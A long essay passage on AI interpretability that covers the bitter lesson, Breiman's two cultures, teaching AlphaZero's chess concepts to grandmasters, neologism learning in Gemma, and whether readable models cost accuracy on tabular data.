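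The claim about efficiency is plausible, since human language had to be speakable and easy for children to learn, and nobody optimised it for computation, but it is still a conjecture. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that learned to prove theorems largely through its own attempts. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that people designed and can read, so it shows that a machine can find unfamiliar proofs but not that it has invented a better language to think in. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

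Sutton does not regard today's language models as clear support for his argument, although many of his readers do. A 2026 assessment published by Econlib lists GPT-3 and its successors as one of three pieces of evidence that he was right. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that such models rely on massive computation but also on a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In *The bitter lesson and the era of experience*, erin-1919 summarises his main complaints, which are that language models learn what people say rather than which actions work, and that they have no goal that involves changing the world.

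These complaints are about the source of the training data. A language model's internal representation is machine-discovered even when people wrote all the text, because optimisation sets the weights. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to find non-human strategies by training with no human data at all, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by its investor Sequoia Capital.

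### Trusting a model because it works

Stockfish's developers could replace a formula they understood with a network they didn't because they could compare the two by performance, which was a better test than reading them. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman had urged his profession to judge models the same way. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Most statisticians, 98% by his guess, assumed they knew the form of its contents, such as a weighted sum plus random noise. They estimated the weights from data and then read them as facts about the world. The minority he belonged to treated the contents as unknown and looked for whatever function best predicted new cases.

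Against the majority, Breiman argued that the weights describe the model, so if the model imitates nature badly, conclusions drawn from the weights may be false, however easy they are to read. He compared two ways of predicting which hepatitis patients would die. The usual weighted sum got 17.4% of cases wrong. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, got 12.3% wrong, although nobody could follow how it reached its predictions. He then scrambled the values of one measurement at a time to see how much worse the forest became, and found that it relied on different measurements from those the readable model had picked out. He concluded that statisticians should want accurate information about the world, and that readability is only one way of getting it.

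Rudin would reply that a carefully built readable model often predicts just as well. When it does, Breiman's argument gives no reason to prefer a random forest.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied a similar standard to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it helps. London concludes that people who insist on explanations from AI systems are asking for something much of good medicine can't provide, and that the systems should be judged on careful evidence that they work.

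He also warns that a convincing theory can distract doctors from checking whether a treatment works. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats die more often than others, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results appeared in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

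London's comparison justifies using an unreadable model only if someone tests the model about as strictly as a drug. The test has to be large, measure what patients care about, such as survival, and compare the model with what doctors already do. Suppose a model makes no serious error in 300 cases. A model with a true error rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so by the usual 5% standard, 300 clean cases rule out only error rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. London would limit each system to the tasks for which testing has shown it to be reliable. A company that retrains its model after approval has a new model that nobody has tested, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same.

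Testing a rule instead of reading it can harm patients. A trial could have exposed the error in the pneumonia project's asthma rule, but only by sending asthmatics home. At the invented death rates used earlier, 25% at home and 6% in intensive care, this would have caused 19 extra deaths for every hundred asthmatics sent home. Doctors found the same error by reading the rule, without that harm. But they could also read every step of the case for the heart drugs, and they still needed a trial to find out that it was wrong.

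### What people still design

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the neural networks that succeeded in computer vision contain a good deal of human knowledge. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so designers made the networks apply the same small filter at every position, an operation called convolution. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs nine weights, whereas a layer that connects every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an output of the same size needs 100 million and would have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each position. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had before.

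Sutton's essay is not quite consistent on this point. He lists symmetries among the things that people should not build in, but praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". *The Bittersweet Lesson* (Theory and Practice, 2025) describes Sutton's contrast as one between general-purpose methods and bespoke solutions that incorporate human knowledge of a field. Convolution is a bit of both, because it contains a fact about pictures but works for birds, x-rays and street signs.

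Later results weakened Brooks's example, but it still partly holds. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut pictures into patches and gave them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which has no built-in convolution. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. DeepMind also removed built-in structure from its protein-folding program. AlphaFold 2 had built-in geometry that made its predictions independent of how a molecule was turned, whereas AlphaFold 3 (2024) learned from randomly rotated examples instead. Built-in structure therefore seems most useful where data are scarce, as they are in much of medicine.

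Stockfish has started using human ideas again. Its developers had given up hope that the old formula would suggest new inputs, but the threat inputs in version 18, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates to 31 January 2026, correspond to one of the formula's named terms. People wrote down the value of each threat for the old term, whereas training sets the value of the new inputs. The developers report a gain of up to 46 Elo points for the release as a whole but don't say how much of it came from the new inputs.

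All this is evidence against the view that people should contribute nothing, but it is weaker support for readable models. A designer who builds in convolution or threat inputs influences what a network can learn easily but still can't say what its 300th number stands for. As Econlib's assessment says, human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to shaping and steering systems that learn.

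### Where success is easy to score

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for which problems this holds. Sutton's examples all have results that a program can check, which might explain their success. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a program can compare a transcript with the words someone actually spoke. Stockfish's developers could measure a difference of 2 Elo points because computers can play 100,000 games without anyone watching. Nobody can run 100,000 bail decisions that way, and a judge can't find out what a prisoner who stayed in jail would have done if released.

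Silver and Sutton reply that an AI system could learn from the world's many measurable results, such as health readings, exam marks and crop yields. For a user who wants to get fitter, a system might track heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would correct the choice of measurements, and TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that this lets the system adjust its reward as the user's goals change. This would extend their method well beyond games. But the heart drugs also did well on an easy measurement, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. More patients died, and feedback would have corrected the error only if someone had been counting deaths.

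A good average can also hide failures in particular cases. Econlib's assessment draws on a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which larger AI systems get better on average but keep making confident errors on tasks close to ones they do well. Users need to know whether the system will get their own case right, but the benchmark score they see covers the whole system.

Leela has failures of this kind. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied one of its networks without the search it normally works with. They found 8,648 puzzles for which the right move appears in a middle layer but the final output favours another move. In 87% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Playing safe is sensible in most chess games, so the network's strong average results don't reveal the problem. When they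 used readable concepts such as king safety to push the network away from caution, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

David Cox, a leading statistician of the majority culture, made a related objection in his comment on Breiman's paper. People often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers a country would avoid if doctors took 10% fewer x-rays. Testing on held-back cases can't answer such questions, and it couldn't have exposed the asthma rule either. Defenders of optimisation can fairly reply that the readable pneumonia model learned the same rule from the same data, although doctors could spot it there.

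## The case for teaching people the machine's concepts

Like Sutton, Been Kim and her colleagues would keep the representation that optimisation finds, but they want people to learn the concepts in it. In their AlphaZero study (Schut et al.), they object that researchers mostly search networks for concepts people already have, which can only find the overlap between human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M). They propose treating AI systems as teachers as well as problem-solvers.

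Lisa Schut, the study's lead author, gives a medical example in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025). She writes that a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors do is useful in itself, but that doctors who learned the reasons behind its diagnoses could also apply those reasons more widely and perhaps make new discoveries.

If people could learn a machine's concepts in this way, they might not have to choose between a strong model and one they can check. Doctors caught the pneumonia project's asthma rule because they already knew how dangerous asthma is. Someone who had learned a machine's concept could likewise question a decision based on it, but only if they knew the concept well enough to notice when it leads to a mistake. Learners would also have something to build on, since McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero.

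### How to find a concept that has no name

TCAV needs examples that people have labelled. Schut and colleagues replace the labels with AlphaZero's own choices between lines of play.

AlphaZero chooses a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies. The search ends with one preferred line and many others that it valued less. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept in the activations explains the preference. The concept may be something the preferred line increases, such as the activity of White's pieces, or something it avoids, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers leave out pairs of lines with similar values, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

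For the remaining pairs they look for a concept vector *v* that ranks the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one after every move:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those at the same point in the rejected line. For a concept that good play keeps low, they reverse the inequality. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so they choose the one whose entries add up to the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This usually leaves most entries at zero, and they do it to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

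The toy network from the chess example has only four activations, so its concept vector is easy to find by hand. With invented numbers, suppose the two lines give these activations:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (0.6, 0, 1.5, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | (0, −0.4, 1.0, 0) |
| After two moves | (0.9, 0.1, 1.7, 0) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0, 1.2, −0.3) |

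A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so the example also requires a gap of at least 1. The smallest vector that achieves this is *v* = (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives gaps of 1.0 and 1.2. The concept is the network's third number, whose meaning is still unclear. But a program can now search for other positions in which the third number is higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. Schut and colleagues call such positions the concept's prototypes and use them as teaching material.

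In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would do so by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

A vector found in this way may combine two ideas that usually occur together. Schut tested ordinary concept vectors for this problem using artificial images, controlling how often red things were also triangles. As the association grew stronger, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" began to look important for a class defined by stripes and triangles. To reduce this risk in the chess study, the researchers also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off one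 or more moves later. The extra comparisons rule out more vectors, but they can't separate two ideas that AlphaZero always uses together.

### Which concepts are teachable and new

The search can return a vector even when the positions share no idea worth learning, so the researchers filtered the candidate vectors. The first filter removed 97.6% of them, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

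The researchers used this filter to test whether a machine could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it, trained that version on some of the concept's prototypes, and checked whether it then chose the full AlphaZero's moves more often in other prototypes. Training on positions picked out by a random vector should not have this effect. The filter applies the transfer test from their definition of a concept. It is weaker evidence that people can learn the concept, because the program being trained and the one it learned from were both versions of AlphaZero.

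The second filter was meant to remove concepts that people already have. The researchers couldn't measure grandmasters' concepts directly, so they used games as a substitute. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. With 17,184 positions, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those from the human games in two late layers. The researchers took this as a sign that these layers might contain concepts missing from human play. The difference doesn't seem to come from AlphaZero's positions being more varied, because in the raw inputs they spanned fewer dimensions than the human positions.

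They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

Suppose a layer has three activations, human games vary only in the first two, and AlphaZero's games vary in all three. The concept vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) can be rebuilt exactly from AlphaZero's games, so its error there is 0. The closest reconstruction from human games is (0, 0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. Novelty is the human-game error minus the AlphaZero error, or 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. The concept counts as new because this is positive.

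The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score is an indirect measure of what people know. It uses directions from AlphaZero's network even for human games, so it measures how the network represents human positions, not how players think about them. Grandmasters may also know an idea that hardly appears in their games, because they consider it too risky or because their opponents avoid the positions where it would work. And since the researchers fitted the concept vectors to AlphaZero's own lines of play, the vectors are probably easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. A high score still makes it more likely that a concept is new to people, but testing whether strong players can already use the concept is a better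 check.

### Four grandmasters take a test

Schut and colleagues did this with four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues report that all four have won a world championship title. The players first solved puzzles taken from the concepts' prototypes, without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero and the player chose the move for the right reasons. All four players scored higher after the teaching phase.

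| Player | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

At the start, some of the best players in the world failed to find AlphaZero's plan most of the time, and one never found it, so the puzzles require something that grandmasters don't already do reliably. These low scores are better evidence of novelty than the comparison of activations.

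The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But they did not learn every concept, and after the teaching, only one player agreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles.

### What else could explain the improvement

The study was very small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Player 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers, and player 4 gained only one. If teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen, so the result is suggestive but would not count as firm evidence in most fields.

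There was no control group either, so the test can't separate learning a concept from other reasons for a higher score. The new puzzles may have been easier. A player who does unusually badly on a dozen puzzles will also tend to do better on the next dozen without any teaching, and the player who started at zero improved most. Or the players may have learned a more general lesson, such as that the natural attacking move is seldom the answer in this test. That would have been enough to make them look beyond the rook capture in the example above.

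A better experiment would have a second group study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles from unrelated concepts, then give both groups the same final test with the puzzles in random order. If only the players who had studied the relevant concept improved, it would be hard to explain their gain by practice or a general idea of AlphaZero's style. With only a few puzzles per concept, the existing results can't show such a difference.

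Agreement with AlphaZero is a reasonable standard in chess, since AlphaZero plays better than any human, but it can miss good play. A position may have two good moves, and a player who finds the one AlphaZero didn't choose would get no credit. Requiring the right reasons makes it less likely that a lucky guess counts, but someone had to judge whether a grandmaster's explanation matched AlphaZero's plan, which AlphaZero does not explain.

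The researchers became a little more cautious in describing their results. The preprint says the study shows that the grandmasters can learn the concepts. The version published in 2025 says the results "suggest an improvement" in the players' ability to find moves that agree with AlphaZero's. Schut's thesis calls the study small-scale.

Even if the gain is real, the players may not have acquired new concepts. Schut and colleagues write that a machine might outperform people because it calculates more, reasons in new ways with knowledge people already have, or has knowledge people lack. They call the last two "superhuman knowledge" and report that the concepts they found often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. Every grandmaster knows how to move a queen from one side of the board to the other, but could learn from AlphaZero's example that this is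 sometimes better than continuing an attack. The researchers suspect that people learn too firmly which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero, which learned without human teachers, connects them more freely.

The distinction hardly matters to a chess player, since both kinds of lesson help win games, but it matters more for the general argument. People may be able to learn a good deal of M − H without a new vocabulary if it consists mostly of familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. If it contains ideas that can't be built from human ones, a few good examples may not be enough. World champions are also about the most capable pupils available for chess. A doctor using a diagnostic model would probably have less time to study and less certain feedback on each answer, and a patient would have even less of both.

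### New words for a language model

The chess study avoided the problem of language by relying on grandmasters' ability to pick up patterns from examples. People mostly communicate with language models in words, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words to do this. They compare these to chess terms such as "fork" and "pin", which save players from describing the whole arrangement of pieces each time.

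A neologism, or newly coined word, should be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues give "doomscroll" as a fairly precise example and "vibe" as a vaguer one. They also think new words keep researchers from reading too much into what they find. Renaming the sentiment neuron's concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that they still have to find out what it means.

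Their method, neologism learning, adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, and it looks up these numbers as the first step in reading text. Neologism learning trains only the new word's embedding and freezes every other number in the model, so the model processes any prompt without the new word exactly as before.

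The training data consist of prompts that contain the new word, each with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that doesn't. Training looks for the embedding *E* that minimises

average of *L*(prompt, chosen response, rejected response),

where the loss *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the chosen response and less likely to produce the rejected one. Nobody writes a definition. The word's meaning is whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, much as a child might work out a word from the situations in which adults use it.

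Hewitt and colleagues tested three new words on Gemma, a small language model from Google whose weights are public. The first was meant to control the length of responses. They substituted it for "ensure" in instructions that asked for 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never kept to these limits on their test prompts when the instructions contained "ensure", but it did much more often with the new word.

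The diversity word was meant to produce a different answer each time. They had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9 and calculated how soon it would hit a randomly chosen target. Random guesses would have a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%, chance of hitting it within ten attempts. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 attempts. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more and the chance of success rose sharply.

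Both words carry human concepts to a machine, while the quality word was meant to carry the machine's concept of a good response to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several responses to each instruction and score them out of 5, then trained the word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they used the new word to ask for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one in rich language. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training had never included a negated form of the word. Over 50 samples each, Gemma gave the good responses an average score of 3.8 and the bad ones 3.2.

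More interestingly, the word still worked with "extremely" and "not", which suggests that the model treated it as part of the language and not just as a switch. But people learned rather little about Gemma's standards from the experiment. They had to read the responses to learn that it favours effusive answers and often scores refusals lowest. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept does not mean that anyone understands it. People can use the new word to call up the concept, but they still have to study it.

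### Models' descriptions of their new words

People can't read the word's embedding, which is a list of numbers, but a language model can describe the word in text. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for a later version of Gemma and prompted it to explain them. One word made the model give wrong answers. Gemma described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training data contained no descriptions of the word.

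Such a description might be a plausible invention, so the researchers tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. If it produced the same behaviour, they counted it as at least partly right. They tried this with seven simple concepts, including long answers, flattery and refusal. For each new word they used 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions, and they tested it on 100 other questions. They scored the results as

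share of the gap closed = (result − ordinary result) ÷ (result in the training examples − ordinary result).

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 1.6 out of 10 for flattery, and the training examples averaged 8.5. Gemma gave "unrivaled" as one synonym for the new word, and asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap, which corresponds to a score of about 3.3.

| In the prompt | Average over seven concepts | Flattery | Frequent use of "like" |
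|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 92% | 103% | 103% |
| Long description | 83% | 100% | 32% |
| First synonym | 25% | 17% | 2% |

On average, the long descriptions were nearly as effective as the words themselves. To produce each description, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into one prompt. For the word that makes Gemma use "like" more often, the researchers suspect that Gemini based the description on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers. In that case, the description would come from Gemini's reading of those answers rather than from any access Gemma has to the word's meaning.

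A description can also score well for the wrong reason. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word did. Its instructions included replying with a single random word or a string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, but a person who read the description would get a poor idea of what an ordinary wrong answer looks like. The test shows that a description has a similar effect to the new word on one measurement, not that it means the same thing.

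Some of the synonyms seem to describe the word that training started from, not what the new word had come to mean. Each new embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept. For short answers the starting word was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the frequent use of "like" it was "single", and the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Even so, "precise" closed 48% of the gap for short answers, so a word can keep its old associations and still affect the new behaviour.

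The strangest result came from an earlier, informal experiment in which the researchers trained Gemma on a new word for one-sentence answers. Gemma listed "lack" as one of the word's synonyms. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same phrase, the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on machines. However, they are relying on their own impression that the word seems unrelated. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing, and it would be easy to test how many people do.

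This is the closest the experiments come to teaching people something new about machine concepts. People learned from a model's own output that using "lack" gets shorter answers from two models, but they still don't know why it works.

The follow-up also trained three words together, for short answers, for answers with many numbers, and for answers that Gemini scores as more probable than a reference answer. The third, called "likely", is a better candidate for a machine-only concept than flattery or length, because it is defined only by a number that another model calculates. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. For answers that had to meet all three conditions, the combined score was 0.48 with the words and 0.39 with the examples. The examples did slightly better for answers that only had to be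 short and contain many numbers, so the new words helped most where people would have found it hardest to say what they wanted.

But Gemma, not a person, learned "likely". The researchers chose the criterion, a program calculated it, and training found an embedding that produces answers that meet it. People can use the word without knowing what makes an answer probable to Gemini, and the experiment did not teach them this. The word gives people more control over Gemma but does not yet add to H.

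### Do people need new words?

Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views in their original paper, including the view that the problem will solve itself because larger models share more and more concepts with people. They reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap, since people don't yet know how to do what such machines do. The objection confuses an increase in shared concepts with a decrease in unshared ones. If people and a machine go from sharing 10 of its 12 concepts to sharing 100 of its 150, the number of shared concepts grows tenfold, but the number of machine-only concepts also grows, from 2 to 50. The reply is too quick as well, because superhuman performance doesn't always involve concepts that people lack. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov with a formula that people had written.

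Another view is that researchers should map every circuit in a network and record what it does, leaving nothing to explain. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for large models. They also note that biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but cannot satisfactorily explain its behaviour. The comparison is not entirely fair, since researchers can read every activation in an artificial network and rerun it as often as they like, which no one can do with a worm. But the toy chess network supports their conclusion, because someone with all its weights would still not know what the third number stands for. If the map also described what each part does, its makers would need words for those descriptions, so the argument about vocabulary would still apply.

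Some researchers would prefer to avoid abstraction and describe the mechanism exactly. Hewitt and colleagues ask how exact that description should be, since it could go from layers to single units to the atoms in the chip. They are right that any useful account leaves things out, but a word may still leave out the wrong things. "Good", in Gemma's sense, covers both a preference for effusive recipes and a preference against refusals, and a user who has only the word can't tell which affected a given score. Someone looking for a rare failure may need the details that the word hides, so new words could supplement the study of mechanisms but can't replace it.

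The most serious objection is that people already have all the words they need. People often learn new things through longer descriptions in familiar words, so perhaps researchers only need better ways to translate machine concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept this way, but they reply that long descriptions are hard to build on. Someone without the word "house", for example, could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

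This is a good argument for coining words, but it conflicts with much of what their title claims, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If a page of ordinary English can convey a concept, then people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. In the follow-up results, long descriptions in plain English closed 83% of the gap, almost as much as the new words, which supports this objection. But the first synonym closed only 25%, so the nearest existing word usually isn't enough, and Hewitt and colleagues are right to warn against relying on it.

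Neither figure settles the question, because people had chosen all seven concepts and could already describe them. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need a concept that nobody could describe at the outset. They would teach it to one group through a description and to another through a new word with examples, then compare how well the groups predict what the model does. Tools that translate activations into text make it easier to give the first group a description.

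The chess study gives more support to the idea that people can learn without adequate descriptions, since its four grandmasters apparently improved from examples alone, without new words. A player who finds AlphaZero's move and can roughly explain it may or may not have understood the concept, depending on what understanding requires. A new word would make it easier for the grandmasters to discuss what they had seen and teach it to others, but they would first have to agree on which positions it applies to.

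## How much accuracy readability costs

Stockfish's developers could measure how much playing strength they lost by using a readable formula, and by the end it was about 250 Elo points. In most other fields, researchers still argue over whether readability reduces accuracy at all. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off contentious in *Improving Explanations*. Some researchers hold that simpler models must be less accurate, while others hold that they seldom are in practice. Both sides have good evidence, largely because they tend to work on different kinds of data.

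### Tables of named variables

Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, which is how often a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Their readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it) and 0.846 for a random forest.

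Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this is the normal result when outcomes are noisy, meaning that two cases with identical data can have different outcomes. For example, one patient may survive while another with the same age, pulse and medical history dies. Recognizing objects in photographs doesn't involve this kind of noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

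Her argument starts from something Breiman noticed, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in conflicting ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work with a precise version. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* for which

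error of *f* ≤ error of the best model + θ.

If the best model gets 15% of the training cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 16% wrong. A larger set is more likely to contain a model that people can read.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, and the simple models are scattered at random among the rest. If 459 of the models are simple, the chance that all of them are outside the set is about 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 1%. If only 0.1% of the models are in the set, there must be about 4,600 simple models for that chance to be as low as 1%.

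Semenova and colleagues admit that random scattering is artificial, so they also give an argument that doesn't need it. They assume that every complex model in the set has a simple one close to it, as a staircase with enough steps stays close to a smooth curve, and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. Suppose the best model has an error of 0.300 and θ is 0.010, so the set includes models with errors up to 0.310. If a complex model has an error of 0.302 and its simple neighbour's error differs from that by at most 0.005, the simple model's error is at most 0.307, so it is in the set too.

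Noise makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%, and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. The first model is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases and the second in 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. With 1,000 test cases, the typical sampling error in the first model's result also rises from about 0.9 points to 1.4.

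Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, base their explanation on this loss of precision, which makes complex models do worse on new cases than in training. Analysts therefore switch to a simpler family of models. In a simpler family, a larger share of the models usually perform almost as well as the best one, as they found in 19 datasets, so an even simpler model is likely to perform well enough.

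The argument doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular table. Semenova, Rudin and Parr say that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods people use. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that most real tables seem to have large Rashomon sets but that it is easy to construct cases with tiny ones. In the proofs, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible family, and a person may still be unable to follow it. The choice of θ also needs defending, because losing even one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 extra errors in 100,000 diagnoses.

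Rudin's historical example is Bruce Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's paper in 2001 and worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac. Hoadley's models used between 27 and 36 characteristics of each borrower and all did equally well on test data. A readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared complex models with plain weighted sums and with decision trees that the computers of the time couldn't optimise properly.

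*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) partly supports her. It compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tables of real data. On the 137 where the task was to predict a quantity, the best method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up curves as the pneumonia model does. Plain weighted sums were near the bottom, so someone who tries only a weighted sum could blame readability for a loss of accuracy that a better readable model would avoid. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, EBMs were slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

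Making a readable model more compact also had drawbacks. A program that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary method, though its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. Another program, which searches for a short equation, did worse on larger tables, apparently because it kept its equations too short to capture finer patterns. But Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with one another, so their results don't measure what people give up by insisting on a readable model.

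Meanwhile, the unreadable competition has improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that trains in advance on large collections of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of the best-known family of these models, contrasts their opacity with the clearer reasoning of traditional methods. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems – because they can't." Several comparisons now suggest otherwise:

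- In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification tables and the boosted-tree program XGBoost averaged 0.828. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.047.
- *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for such models, puts their usual lead over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. It adds that boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled tables.
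- *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. TabPFN-3 did better on 13 of 14 tables of loan defaults and on 6 of 7 tables of the losses that followed.

The credit result is the hardest for Rudin to explain, because loan defaults are noisy and credit scoring was Hoadley's own field. If each program had an even chance on each of the 14 loan-default tables, TabPFN-3 would win at least 13 of them only about once in 1,100 tries. However, a consistent lead can still be small.

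None of these three comparisons directly measures how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, since boosted trees are hard to read too. If EBMs generally match boosted trees, as their predecessor did on the pneumonia data, they would score perhaps two or three points below TabPFN. This is a rough guess because it combines results from different tables.

TabPFN's lead is also consistent with the theory. The models in a Rashomon set do about equally well on the training data, but they may differ on new cases. A network that has already trained on many other tables may be better at choosing among these models. If so, a readable model might recover part of the lead by training on TabPFN's predictions. To find out, researchers would have to compare EBMs, optimised trees, boosted trees, TabPFN and readable models trained on its predictions, using the same tables and equal tuning.

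They would also have to check that people understand the variables. Rossberg and colleagues had people rate how understandable the variables were in two tables, one on phone customers who might switch provider and one on bodily signs of smoking. From the ten most predictive variables in each table, they kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy remained high, but they haven't yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations clearer.

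### Images

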